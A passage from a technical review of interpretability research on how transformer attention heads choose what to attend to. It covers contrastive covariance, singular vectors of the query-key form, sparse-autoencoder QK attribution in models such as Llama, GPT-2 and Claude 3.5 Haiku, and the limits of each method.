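where $z_1'$ is the value in the mismatching key. All the terms in $z_2$ have cancelled, and the middle factor has only $r_1$ rows, so the rank of $\Delta C_1$ is at most $r_1$.

Lee and colleagues used 8-dimensional head spaces, with $r_1$ and $r_2$ between 2 and 6, and 16-dimensional ones, with both between 4 and 12. The heads found the right label 99% of the time, except in the 8-dimensional version with continuous variables, where accuracy was about 85%. The method recovered both ranks as long as the two variables fitted into the head space together. In one 16-dimensional head, $z_1$ had three coordinates. When they projected the queries and keys onto the recovered directions for $z_1$, both fell on the same eight corners of a cube, one for each possible value of $z_1$.

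They then tested whether the head uses these directions. They took the keys of the correct item $a$ and another item $b$ and swapped only the parts that lie in the recovered subspace:

$$\tilde k_a = k_a + V V^T (k_b - k_a), \qquad \tilde k_b = k_b + V V^T (k_a - k_b)$$

where the columns of $V$ are the right singular vectors for the property. On 51,200 test samples, swapping the parts for both variables moved all of the attention from $a$ to $b$. Random subspaces of the same size moved less. That comparison loses its force when $r_1 + r_2$ is close to the size of the head space, because swapping almost any subspace that large exchanges nearly the entire keys.

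### When the features do not fit into the head

With more coordinates than dimensions, the recovered ranks no longer matched the true ones. To see why, Lee and colleagues computed how strongly each coordinate in the selector interacts with each coordinate in the items:

$$G = B^T W_Q^T W_K A$$

In the version with continuous variables, $G$ was nearly diagonal when the head space was large enough, so each coordinate interacted almost only with itself. The heads had split $z_1$ and $z_2$ into their separate coordinates, although the researchers had defined each variable as one feature. When the head space was too small, off-diagonal entries appeared because the head had put several coordinates into overlapping directions (superposition).

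The researchers suggest that the softmax makes this overlap mostly harmless. For example, suppose $W_Q$ and $W_K$ map three query features and three key features to the same three directions in a two-dimensional head space, 120° apart. If a matching pair scores 10, a mismatching pair scores −5, because the cosine of 120° is −0.5. If the head attends over three tokens, each with a different key feature, each wrong token receives a weight of about $e^{-15}$, or 0.0000003. The overlap is large in the scores but has practically no effect on the attention pattern.

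### Categories in Llama

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, starting with filter heads. Given a list of items and a question about a category, these heads attend to the items in that category. The researchers wrote 2,000 prompts and selected the three heads that most favoured the right items. They took the queries from the last token and used items in the category as matching keys and the other items as mismatching keys.

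For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), the contrastive covariance had rank one. This may say little about how the model represents categories, because the design nearly guarantees it. In the contrast for fruits, every query asks for fruits. If the remaining variation in the queries is unrelated to which items are in the list, the expectation factorises:

$$\Delta C \approx \bar q\, (\bar k^+ - \bar k^-)^T$$

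The bars denote averages. A matrix of this form always has rank one, no matter how many dimensions the head uses to distinguish fruits from vehicles.

The categories' relative positions are more informative. Lee and colleagues projected queries and keys onto the five directions and looked at the main axes of variation. The first axis separated queries from keys, while on the second and third, the queries for a category lined up with the keys of its items. The gap along the first axis need not affect attention, since the softmax cancels any offset that all keys share. With 13 categories, the keys again formed clear clusters.

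Swapping the five-dimensional parts of two keys moved attention from an item in the right category to one in a wrong category far more effectively than swapping a random five-dimensional part. It did not move all of the attention, so the heads must also use some of their other 123 dimensions. The researchers changed only the keys, so the test supports the key-side directions more directly than the query-side ones.

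### Order and identity in binding

Their other case was binding, the ability to keep track of which things belong together. A prompt lists nine objects and the box each one is in, and the model has to name the box that contains one of them, such as the jam. Earlier research had found that models use at least two cues, the object's place in the list and its identity. Lee and colleagues call these the order and lexical mechanisms.

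To isolate order, they shuffled the list but kept the objects and the question the same, then compared the box at the queried object's place with boxes at other places. They tested the result on questions about objects they had not used to find the directions. To isolate identity, they paired prompts that differed only in the queried object and compared the two objects' boxes. With 3,000 prompts, they found nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time.

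Order usually had rank 2 or 3, and identity rank 9 or 10. The rank for order is a real finding here because the queries vary. With nine places in the list, $\Delta C$ could have had rank up to eight, so the heads represent the places in fewer dimensions than the design allows. Each head's rank levelled off once the researchers had included enough objects.

Swapping either part alone moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces with the same number of dimensions had a negligible effect. Lee and colleagues also ran such swaps for filter and binding heads in Qwen 3-4B Instruct, but the ranks given here are for Llama.

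They also used the subspaces to divide up individual scores. With $P$ for the projection onto a subspace of the query space, they split the query into

$$q_{\text{order}} = P_{\text{order}}\, q, \qquad q_{\text{lex}} = P_{\text{lex}} (q - q_{\text{order}}), \qquad q_\perp = q - q_{\text{order}} - q_{\text{lex}}$$

and multiplied each part by the keys. The three results add up exactly to the original scores. In the example they show, identity contributes more than order, perhaps only because it has more dimensions. Order also favours one wrong box and identity another, which the attention pattern after the softmax may hide. A part of the scores remains that neither accounts for.

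A large remainder does not necessarily mean that much of the attention is unexplained, because any amount it adds equally to all tokens cancels in the softmax. The split divides only the query, so the share for order includes everything in the key that lies along the query's order directions, whether or not it concerns order. If the two subspaces overlap, the shared part counts as order, because the researchers remove the order component first.

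### The need to name the property

Lee and colleagues note that contrastive covariance finds only what someone thought to look for. They add that without such guidance the results may be hard to interpret, since several components could make the head attend to the same token.

The name given to a subspace can also be wrong. In prompts with a fixed format, the third box in the list always appears at about the same place in the text, so the contrast for order does not distinguish "third in the list" from "about thirty tokens in". Successful swaps would not distinguish them either, because both would change together. Separating them would require prompts with sentences of different lengths.

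### Singular vectors of the QK form

Franco and Crovella avoid choosing a property by decomposing the weights. Inserting the SVD of the QK form into the score gives

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

with 64 terms for a head in GPT-2 Small. Here $u_k$ and $v_k$ are directions in the residual stream, and they do not depend on the arbitrary basis of the head space. Each term is large only if the attending token has a large component along $u_k$ and the attended token has one along $v_k$.

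The method is based on the hypothesis that when a head attends to a token because of a few features, only a few of the 64 terms are large. It treats the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise, and the remaining terms as the signal. If the terms are 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −2, the last four add up to −1 and count as noise, so the signal consists of 6 and 3. Different pairs of tokens can have different terms in the signal.

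The test used GPT-2 Small on 256 prompts for indirect object identification (IOI), with 106 different names. It covered only cases in which a head gives more than half of its attention to one token, and excluded attention to the first token of the text. The signal typically had 20 terms or fewer, often just two or three.

Counts this small can arise by chance. The sum of 64 independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is typically around 8 in size. When the sum is positive, the largest four or five numbers already add up to that much, so the rule would treat all the others as noise. A low count is therefore convincing only if it is lower than arbitrary directions would give.

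### When singular vectors match features

The algebra does not imply that a singular vector is a feature. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, a 2026 paper from the same group, examines when it is one, using a toy model that learns its features and its attention head together.

The toy model has 20 features but only 10 dimensions. Each token is a sum of features with random strengths. One part of the loss trains the model to recover these strengths from the token, and the other trains a head to attend when certain pairs of features are present, one in the query token and the other in the key token. Without the head, the features formed ten pairs of opposite directions. With a head trained to attend when feature 0 was in the query token and feature 1 was in the key token, the QK form developed one large singular value. Its left singular vector pointed along feature 0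 and its right singular vector along feature 1. Both features also became orthogonal to all the others.

The result held for 20 pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions, where the singular values followed the importance of the pairs. During training, the most important pair aligned first. The researchers attribute the alignment to training, which turns the singular vectors towards the features to reduce the attention loss and moves the features apart to reduce the reconstruction loss. Alignment also occurred with rotary position embeddings, but it failed when each feature was present in fewer than about 4% of tokens, because the pairs then occurred too rarely for the head to learn them.

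The second half of this explanation may not carry over to language models. The toy model has a single head, so training can arrange the features to suit that head. In a language model, many heads read from the same residual stream, and they may need incompatible arrangements. The paper leaves open how heads would share singular vectors among features.

### Reading directions and feature directions

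The paper also derives what the singular vectors should be when only one pair of features matters. Let $x_1$ be the relevant feature on the query side and $y_1$ the one on the key side, and let $\Sigma_X$ be the sum of $x x^T$ over all features that can occur in query tokens, with $\Sigma_Y$ defined in the same way for keys. Then

$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1$$

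The proof assumes a target head that already has this form and shows that training would recover only that head. It does not derive the form from the softmax loss alone.

The inverse matrix corrects for overlap between features. Suppose the query tokens can contain $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and an irrelevant feature $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The formula gives $u_1 = (0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $x_2$ and has a cosine of only 0.8 with $x_1$. This is sensible for a head that should ignore $x_2$. But it means a singular vector is the direction along which a head reads a feature, which can differ from the feature's own direction. The encoder and decoder directions of an SAE latent can differ in the same way.

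The two directions coincide when the features are spread evenly over all dimensions, because $\Sigma_X$ is then a multiple of the identity matrix. The researchers measure the departure from evenness with a number that is zero in this case, and prove a bound on the angle between the singular vector and the feature. If the departure is the same for queries and keys, the bound is informative only when the departure is below about 0.11. For the latents of residual-stream SAEs in GPT-2 Small, they found departures between 10 and 55, so the bound is uninformative for that model.

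They therefore tested such departures in the toy model by stretching the features along one random direction, holding them fixed and training only the head. The average cosine between features and their closest singular vectors stayed above 0.75. A random direction in ten dimensions already has a cosine of about 0.6 with the closest of ten perpendicular vectors, so this result is weaker than it seems. Multiplying the singular vectors by $\Sigma_X$, which undoes the correction, improved the match considerably. In a language model, this requires estimating $\Sigma_X$, and hence the features that the method was supposed to find.

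### Sparse scores in Pythia and GPT-2

The true features of a language model are unknown, so the paper tests a consequence of alignment between singular vectors and features. If they align and only a few features are responsible for the attention, only a few terms of a token's relative score should be large. The relative score is the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. The paper uses it because adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax output.

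For a list of $n$ terms, the paper measures this with

$$S(v) = \frac{\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k |v_k|\big)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k v_k^2}$$

which is 1 when all the terms have the same size and $1/n$ when only one is non-zero. Normally distributed random terms would give about 0.64.

The researchers followed 12 heads of Pythia-160M through training on one IOI prompt. The average $S(v)$ fell, as it had in the toy model, which means the scores became sparser. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the fall disappeared, so the sparsity depends on the particular directions. The counts from 2024 lacked this comparison, which is good evidence that singular vectors are a better basis for these scores than arbitrary directions.

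This sparsity is weaker evidence that each singular vector is a feature. If several features always occur together in IOI sentences, one singular vector could respond to their sum and the score would still be sparse. Some heads also remained much less sparse than others, perhaps because they use more features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* does not directly examine features in language models, and it mentions that some singular vectors may follow directions that are merely common in the residual stream.

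### How the number of directions varies by head

Researchers who want to make long texts cheaper to process have measured the singular values of individual heads in larger models. They summarise them as an effective rank. One divides the singular values by their sum to get fractions $p_k$ and computes

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 have an effective rank of 3.4, and four equal ones have an effective rank of 4.

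In *Autonomy-of-Heads*, Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B's heads with a low effective rank tend to attend to distant tokens, while those with a high effective rank mostly attend to recent ones. They also hid a password in texts of 32,000 tokens and restricted some of the heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct to the first 128 and last 256 tokens. The model soon failed to find the password when they restricted low-rank heads first, but starting with high-rank heads had little effect. On the LongBench tasks, the model scored 48.65 with full attention in every head, 47.55 when only the lower-rank half kept full attention, 30.89 when a random half did, and 23.31 when only the higher-rank half did.

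In these models, the heads that retrieve distant content have a few dominant pairs of directions, while the heads that attend to nearby text spread their strength over many pairs. The order of the heads hardly changed when Yang and colleagues included rotary position embeddings, with rank correlations above 0.98.

Heads also differ in how many directions are needed to reproduce their attention. Raza, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Attend at the Right Resolution*, selected tokens using only the directions with the largest singular values, then measured the share of a head's true attention that fell on those tokens. One head reached 99.2% with eight directions, while another needed 64 to reach 95.1%. They compute effective rank from squared singular values, which gives 2.3 instead of 3.4 in the example above, so their effective ranks are not comparable with those of Yang and colleagues. These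 differences are not always important. Choosing the number of directions separately for each head, instead of using the average for all heads, raised their normalised measure of captured attention only from 91.6% to 93.4%.

A term with a large singular value does not necessarily contribute much on real text, and the same is true of a large entry in Wynroe and Sharkey's table of latent pairs. In the Pythia heads, terms with some of the smallest singular values often contributed the most. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores the input and the softmax. Discarding the small singular values may preserve most of the attention on average but still remove directions that matter for a particular task.

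### What perpendicular directions cannot represent

A head in GPT-2 Small has at most 64 pairs of singular vectors, and the vectors on each side are perpendicular to one another. If the head distinguishes more than 64 features, or if its features are not perpendicular, the singular vectors cannot match all of them.

If the three features 120° apart in a two-dimensional head space are perpendicular in the residual stream, the QK form has two equal singular values, so any two perpendicular directions in the relevant plane are valid singular vectors. If one singular vector is as close as possible to the first feature, with a cosine of 0.82, the other has a cosine of 0.71 with the second feature and −0.71 with the third, so it represents a contrast between two features that may never occur together. A dictionary like the one Wynroe and Sharkey trained could have a separate latent for each of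 the three features.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* reports a milder failure in its toy model. When a head with five dimensions had to respond to between five and ten pairs of features, most singular vectors matched one pair each, but the least important pairs all shared the singular vector with the smallest singular value. The head could not distinguish those pairs and sometimes combined features from different pairs. The pairs differed in importance, which gives each singular value a different size and so fixes the directions of the singular vectors. These directions are not fixed when the features are equally important, as in the 120° example.

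Nearly equal singular values have a similar effect, because a small change in the weights can then rotate the singular vectors a long way. We expect this to be worse in heads with a high effective rank, whose singular values are closer together. If so, singular vectors should be most reliable in the heads that retrieve distant content.

Contrastive covariance handles overlapping features better because it gives each property its own subspace, and these subspaces need not be perpendicular. It is still limited by the number of dimensions in the head space, and in the toy task it no longer recovered the true ranks when the variables did not fit in that space.

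### Tracing where the directions come from

Singular vectors also help to find out which earlier parts of a model caused a head to attend to a token. For this, Franco and Crovella project what an earlier head wrote at each position onto the directions in the signal. If an earlier head added $o_i$ at the attending position and $o_j$ at the attended position, and $S$ is the set of terms in the signal, its two contributions are

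$$c_i = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; u_k \cdot o_i, \qquad c_j = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; v_k \cdot o_j$$

The square root splits the strength of each term equally between the two sides. The whole procedure needs only one run of the model and, unlike path patching, no altered prompts.

ACC++, the method of Franco and colleagues, builds on this idea. ACC stands for attention-causal communication, the problem of finding the small part of the earlier contributions that causes a head to attend from one given token to another. ACC++ uses left singular vectors to find the causes at the attending position and right singular vectors to find those at the attended position. It then repeats this for the heads it has found, working back through the model to produce a graph of the circuit for one prompt.

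Treating the two positions separately helps in studying query-side and key-side features, because the graph then distinguishes heads that changed a later head's queries from heads that changed its keys. In IOI, for example, the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers through the queries.

ACC++ doesn't provide a fixed vocabulary, because its signal is a selection of directions for one head and one pair of tokens, and the selection may differ on another prompt. A dictionary latent has the same direction on every prompt, so a researcher can collect the texts that activate it and try to interpret it.

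### One property, two vectors

In the task Lee and colleagues designed, the same variable has unrelated directions in the selector and in the items, and the heads learned to match them anyway. A head can therefore compare a property across two tokens that represent it differently. This result doesn't show whether language models do the same, because the researchers built the difference into the task.

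The results for Llama do not show whether $W_Q$ and $W_K$ read the same directions from the residual stream. The queries and keys for a category line up within the head space, as they must for their match to raise the score, but this could happen whether those directions are the same or different. The last token represents that the question asks for fruits, while an item in the list represents that it is a fruit, so the two sides also contain different facts.

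Singular vectors are easier to compare because $u_k$ and $v_k$ both lie in the residual stream, so the angle between them is meaningful. If they are the same vector, the head responds to the same direction at both the query and key positions. In the toy model of *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, they were different, again by design, because the head had to respond to one feature in the query token and another in the key token.

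Even if the angle between $u_k$ and $v_k$ is large in a language model, the property may still have only one direction, because each singular vector also depends on the other features on its side (query or key), as the formulas for $u_1$ and $v_1$ show. Suppose that the property has the direction $(1, 0)$ in both tokens. If the query tokens can also contain an irrelevant feature with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the key tokens can contain one with direction $(0, 1)$, then $u_1 = (0.8, -0.6)$ and $v_1 = (1, 0)$. The head then reads the property along two different vectors, although the model writes it along only one.

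Telling these cases apart requires an independent estimate of the directions in which the model writes its features. The latents of residual-stream SAEs are an obvious candidate. Franco and Crovella consider their approach complementary to SAEs and leave the question of how their directions relate to SAE directions to future research.

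## Residual-stream SAE features inserted into the QK form

Unlike singular vectors, the latents of a residual-stream SAE already come with texts that activate them. A researcher can insert these latents into the QK form without training anything new, a method Kamath and colleagues call QK attribution. It splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of latents, one active at the attending token and one at the attended token. If a few readable pairs account for most scores, the residual-stream dictionary may be good enough for attention.

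### Multiplying out a score

Suppose an SAE with offset $b_d$ describes the residual vectors at both positions, with errors $e_i$ and $e_j$:

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(x_i)\, d_a + b_d + e_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_b f_b(x_j)\, d_b + b_d + e_j$$

With $B = W_Q^T W_K$ for the QK form and $r_i = x_i - e_i$ for the reconstruction at the attending token, the score is

$$x_i^T B\, x_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\; d_a^T B\, d_b + \sum_b f_b(x_j)\; b_d^T B\, d_b + e_i^T B\, x_j + r_i^T B\, e_j + r_i^T B\, b_d$$

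The first sum contains the pairs of latents, each weighted by how active both are. The second sum is how much the key latents raise or lower the attention score regardless of the query. The next two terms contain everything that involves an SAE error. The last term is the same for every attended token, so the softmax cancels it, at least in a model without rotary embeddings and with an SAE trained on the normalised residual stream.

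The entries $d_a^T B\, d_b$ form the same kind of table that Wynroe and Sharkey pruned with a mask, but these directions were not trained to reproduce attention. With 50 active latents at each position, one score has 2,500 pairwise terms, compared with about 200 to 400 for Wynroe and Sharkey's transcoders.

The terms add up to the score exactly for any set of directions, including random ones, because the error terms make up the difference. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the latents are the right units. That has to be judged by how few terms are large, whether their meanings fit the text, and how changing them affects the attention.

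SAE errors also matter more here than in a reconstruction of a single vector, because the score is a product of the query and the key, and both contain errors. If the latents supply 90% of what matters in the query and 90% of what matters in the key, pairs of latents account for only 81% of the score. Pairs of a latent and an error account for another 18%, and pairs of errors for the remaining 1%.

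### From Othello to GPT-2 Small

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an early form of this decomposition on a 1.2-million-parameter transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. They trained dictionaries on the output of each attention and MLP layer instead of on the residual stream. Since the residual stream is the sum of these outputs, they could still substitute the latents into the QK form.

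One head in layer 1 attends to the opponent's moves. He et al. broke down its attention score from token 14, a black move, to token 13, a white one. The largest terms paired components that mark the attending move as black with components that mark the attended move as white. These components included the position embeddings, because players nearly always take turns and a move's position therefore usually reveals its colour.

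The terms in this example are readable, but the full list is very long. He and colleagues counted about 1,000 active latents in each residual vector, which implies around a million pairs for one score. The residual stream has only 128 dimensions, so 1,000 active latents are not a sparse code for it. Adding up separate dictionaries for all the earlier layers probably raises the count, because several of them can represent the same fact.

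*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024) applied the decomposition to GPT-2 Small, with SAEs for attention outputs and transcoders for MLPs. In one induction prompt about "WebM" video, the model has just read "Web" for the second time and predicts "M". An induction head in layer 5 attends to the first "M". The feature pairs that contribute most to its attention score match "the current token is Web" in the query with "the previous token was Web" in the key.

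The head uses some latents to score a token and copies from others at the same position, as the theory of induction predicts. A latent for "M" supplies 35% of the activity of the output latent that promotes "M", and seven related latents supply another 33%. The dictionaries used to find this were trained without reference to queries, keys or values.

A head in layer 1 attends to square brackets regardless of the current token. Ge and colleagues attribute this mainly to the head's query bias interacting with bracket latents in the keys, so a list of only latent pairs would omit the main cause.

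Ge and colleagues also compared two versions of the indirect object identification sentence, one with "Mary and John" and one with "John and Mary". The model answers "Mary" in both cases and uses the same heads, but the latents differ. When "Mary" comes second, the name movers attend to it through a latent for an entity that follows "and". When "Mary" comes first, the relevant latent represents a person or thing likely to be the main topic. This fits Makelov and colleagues' finding that the name movers' keys mostly represent a name's place in the sentence. However, Ge and colleagues describe their interpretation as non-rigorous and say their analysis of particular inputs might not generalise.

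### Aunts, antonyms and test answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath et al., at Anthropic, applied QK attribution to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger commercial model, using an SAE trained on the residual stream at each layer. He et al. had argued against this approach because latents at different depths belong to different dictionaries, which makes it hard to see what a layer added. Kamath et al. tried two alternatives that used dictionaries for the attention layers, but errors accumulated from layer to layer and dominated the results.

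Their first example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". They selected the heads that carry most of the information from the first "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Two kinds of match raise these heads' scores, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles.

To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues scaled down the latents for "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally", but only where the selected heads use them to compute attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The values were intact, so the heads could still have copied the name, but they no longer attended to it. The intervention had to cover roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When the attention patterns of the other heads were frozen, fewer than half as many were enough, which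 suggests that later heads normally compensate.

The earlier step, in which information about "Aunt" reaches "Sally", also depended on content. Query latents for first names interacted with key latents for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". In the standard account of induction, a previous-token head performs this step by position alone.

A longer version of the prompt has "Aunt Mary Sue" in the first sentence and ends in "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two matches contribute independently:

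| | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| **Query: "Mary"** | strong | weak |
| **Query: name of an aunt or uncle** | weak | strong |

A head with only one pair of directions could not produce this table. Each entry would be the product of a number for the query latent and a number for the key latent, so if each latent's number were 2, all four entries would be 4. A table with two strong entries on the diagonal and weak ones elsewhere requires a QK form of rank at least two. Kamath and colleagues found other contributions, including one from the query bias and key latents for names, and they call the two-match picture "a dramatic oversimplification".

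The example also provides mixed evidence on whether query-side and key-side features differ. One match pairs "Mary" with "the token after Mary", which are different facts about a position, while the other match has the same description on both sides.

In a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), latents for opposites in the query interact with latents for adjectives in the key. Suppressing the query latents made the model predict "petit" or similar words, such as "faible". Suppressing the adjective latents in the key had a similar but smaller effect. In this example, the query represents a task and the key represents a kind of word the task can apply to.

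Kamath and colleagues posed a multiple-choice question asking what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The heads that select option B respond to a "correct answer" latent on its tokens. The query bias gives these heads a constant tendency to attend to correct answers, and query latents for the multiple-choice context strengthen it. The researchers tested this by reducing the "correct answer" latents in the keys for B while adding them to the keys for A or C, and report that the experiments validated the mechanism. Although the heads attend to B because of a latent for correctness, the information they copy is the label B.

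### Heads that check whether two things agree

In one of these cases, the prompt asks for a yes or no answer to whether a banana is yellow. Two sets of heads compare the stated colour directly with "banana". Concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and discordance heads do so when the two conflict. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with "yellow", but did not find clear evidence of this.

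The same pairs of latents affect concordance and discordance heads with opposite signs. "Yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raise the scores of concordance heads and lower those of discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" do the reverse. So one residual-stream dictionary can describe both kinds of head with the same latents.

Kamath and colleagues then changed only the queries at the word "yellow", adding one latent for red and subtracting one for yellow. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from Yes to No. In a separate experiment, scaling the output of a single head also reversed the answer. Turning No into Yes with a concordance head took more scaling than turning Yes into No with a discordance head. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement,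 so more checks would have to succeed for the model to accept it.

The heads play similar roles in arithmetic. Given "18+5=23?", the query at "23" contains latents for numbers spaced five apart, and these interact with the latent for "5" in the key. Replacing 5 with 6 reverses the signs of the contributions. Again, there was no clear sign that the model calculated the sum first.

Even without an SAE, the eigenvalues of the QK form show part of the difference. They tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads, so the concordance heads generally favour matches and the discordance heads generally favour mismatches. The SAE latents show which properties the heads compare in a particular sentence.

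### Errors, competition and position

In some of these cases, the SAE's error prevents a full explanation. Kamath and colleagues could not trace how the model produced the "correct answer" latents on "1945", because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens. The error could be noise or a feature that attention needs, and QK attribution cannot distinguish the two.

The method also explains each score separately. It can compute attributions for every token, including negative ones, but a researcher has to inspect them by hand to find out which rival tokens mattered. The pairs in the "Aunt Sally" example don't account for position, so they don't explain why a head should use the most recent person when a text mentions several people with titles. In models with rotary embeddings, each pair would also need a separate entry for every distance.

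Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, account for some of the competition between tokens. They try to predict when a latent of a head's output will be active in GPT-2 Small. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on each head's output and used existing residual-stream SAEs with 24,576 latents for the input.

For an output latent with encoder direction $u$, they give each input latent $k$ a value score and each pair of a query latent $q$ and a key latent $k$ an attention score:

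$$\text{value}(k) = d_k^T W_V^T u, \qquad \text{attn}(q,k) = d_q^T W_Q^T W_K\, d_k$$

If both scores are positive, the pair becomes a rule that predicts the output latent will be active whenever $q$ is active on the current token and $k$ is active on the same token or an earlier one. For example, a latent in the first layer is active on "then" when "If" appears earlier.

There are about 604 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 key latents with the highest value scores and the 100 best query latents for each, then ranked these 10,000 pairs by their weights or by their measured influence on the output latent. About 100 pairs were enough to describe most output latents well. Results were worse in later layers, which needed more pairs. These counts are for predicting one output latent across many texts, so a single attention score may need far fewer.

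The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts that most strongly activated an output latent with random texts that didn't activate it. Friedman and colleagues note that few of the random texts will resemble the activating ones, so the test may miss false predictions.

The researchers also found rules that depend on a word being absent. One output latent is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" attends to "://". If "twitter" also appears in the text, it receives a higher attention score than "://" but has a slightly negative value score, so it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the output latent. Most output latents had at least one such distractor. The researchers tested this for the first layer by adding one to four copies of a distractor to the start of a text, and more copies reduced the activity further.

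A head can also count repeated words: one output latent in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. Its activity depends on how much of the total attention the repeated word receives, so no single pair of tokens explains it.

Choosing candidates by their value scores assumes that the latents that attract attention are also the ones the head moves. Friedman and colleagues point out that a head could instead find the previous token by its position and then copy whether it was an adjective. The weaker results in later layers might therefore come from the SAE, longer chains of computation, or this assumption. They also doubt that residual-stream latents are the best units for such rules, and suggest training SAEs on queries and keys or training the input dictionary together with the output one.

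### How many latents specialise in attention?

Most of these studies start from a prompt, but Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used only the weights to look for latents with a specialised role in attention. They took residual-stream SAEs for two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B and passed every latent's decoder direction through the next layer's query and key matrices.

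They then simulated attention among the latents. Each latent in turn acts as a query, and all the latents in the dictionary compete as keys. If $a_{ij}^h$ is the share of attention that latent $i$ gives latent $j$ in head $h$, the criteria are

$$\text{query specialist: } \sum_{j \in \text{top 10}} a_{ij}^h > 0.95, \qquad \text{key hub: } \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i \in \text{top 10}} a_{ij}^h > 0.25$$

A query specialist thus gives nearly all its attention to ten keys or fewer, while a key hub receives on average more than a quarter of the attention of its ten strongest queries. One qualifying head is enough. Averaged over layers, the shares of latents that passed were:

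| Model | Query specialists (above 0.95) | Looser threshold (0.50) | Key hubs (above 0.25) | Looser threshold (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.54% | 59.29% | 2.90% | 14.16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.82% | 72.84% | 6.15% | 27.31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.75% | 21.14% | 0.85% | 3.57% |

The criterion for a key hub is stricter by design, and a latent can be important to one query without being important to ten. These figures therefore do not imply that queries have more specialised features than keys.

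The percentages also depend heavily on the simulation. Liu and Deng normalise each latent as if it were the entire residual vector. If a latent makes up a tenth of the vector on each side, the pair's actual score is a hundredth of the simulated one, so the simulated softmax is much too sharp. They show that normalising the latents separately mostly preserves their rank order, but a threshold of 0.95 also depends on the size of the scores. On the other hand, the simulation is too strict because its softmax covers thousands of latents, while a real one covers only the tokens in the text.

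Liu and Deng suggest that Llama's figures are lower partly because its dictionary is larger, with 32,768 latents compared with 16,384 for Gemma-2-9B. They suggest that a larger dictionary creates more competition between latents and splits one feature into several weaker ones. More competition alone probably explains little of the gap. Doubling the number of rivals roughly halves the odds in favour of the top ten keys, so undoing the doubling would be like lowering the threshold from 0.95 (odds of 19 to 1) to about 0.905 (9.5 to 1). Even lowering it to 0.90 raises Llama's share only to 11.71%. Feature splitting could have a greater effect.

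They also tested the specialists on text. They removed each specialist at the position where it was most active, then compared the change in attention with the change from removing a non-specialist latent active at the same position. Specialists had the larger effect in 93% to 100% of pairs for queries and 88% to 98% for keys. The median ratio of the specialist's effect to the non-specialist's ranged from 43 to 2,161 for queries, typically about 100, and from 9 to 37 for keys.

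The comparison may exaggerate the difference. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the latents' decoder directions but don't report matching how active the latents were, and they chose each prompt because it strongly activated the specialist. For queries, they measured the KL divergence, which grows with the square of the change in the scores when that change is small. A specialist ten times as active as its comparison latent would therefore have about a hundred times the effect on that measure, even if both directions mattered equally to the head. For keys, they measured the change in attention directly, so the ratio would be about ten.

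In both Gemma-2 models, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers, matching the models' alternation between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the full text. Llama has neither the alternation nor the pattern. This result is harder to attribute to the thresholds. Residual-stream latents therefore reflect something about the heads that read them, although the SAE was trained without reference to those heads.

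### One head across many texts

A head may do something entirely different on texts outside a case study. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows a head's attention over a large data set and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens. They trained its dictionary of 10 million features as a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that represents several layers together.

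One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku performs a loose form of induction on rhymes. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The top-scoring feature pair matches an "ea" sound at the end of a line in the query with a line break after an "ee" sound in the key. The values indicate that the token is a line break, and the head's output promotes another line break. The head uses the sound only for scoring, so the features that determine where it attends differ from those it moves.

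Another head, which the researchers already knew measured the width of a line of text, also has two unrelated functions. It connects the parts of long words and the parts of years, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. Attributions for individual years paired "the current token is 1" with the three digits that follow. By testing every year, the researchers found that the head stops attending strongly after 1986, which the attributions had not shown. A correct explanation of one score can therefore fail to reveal the head's general rule.

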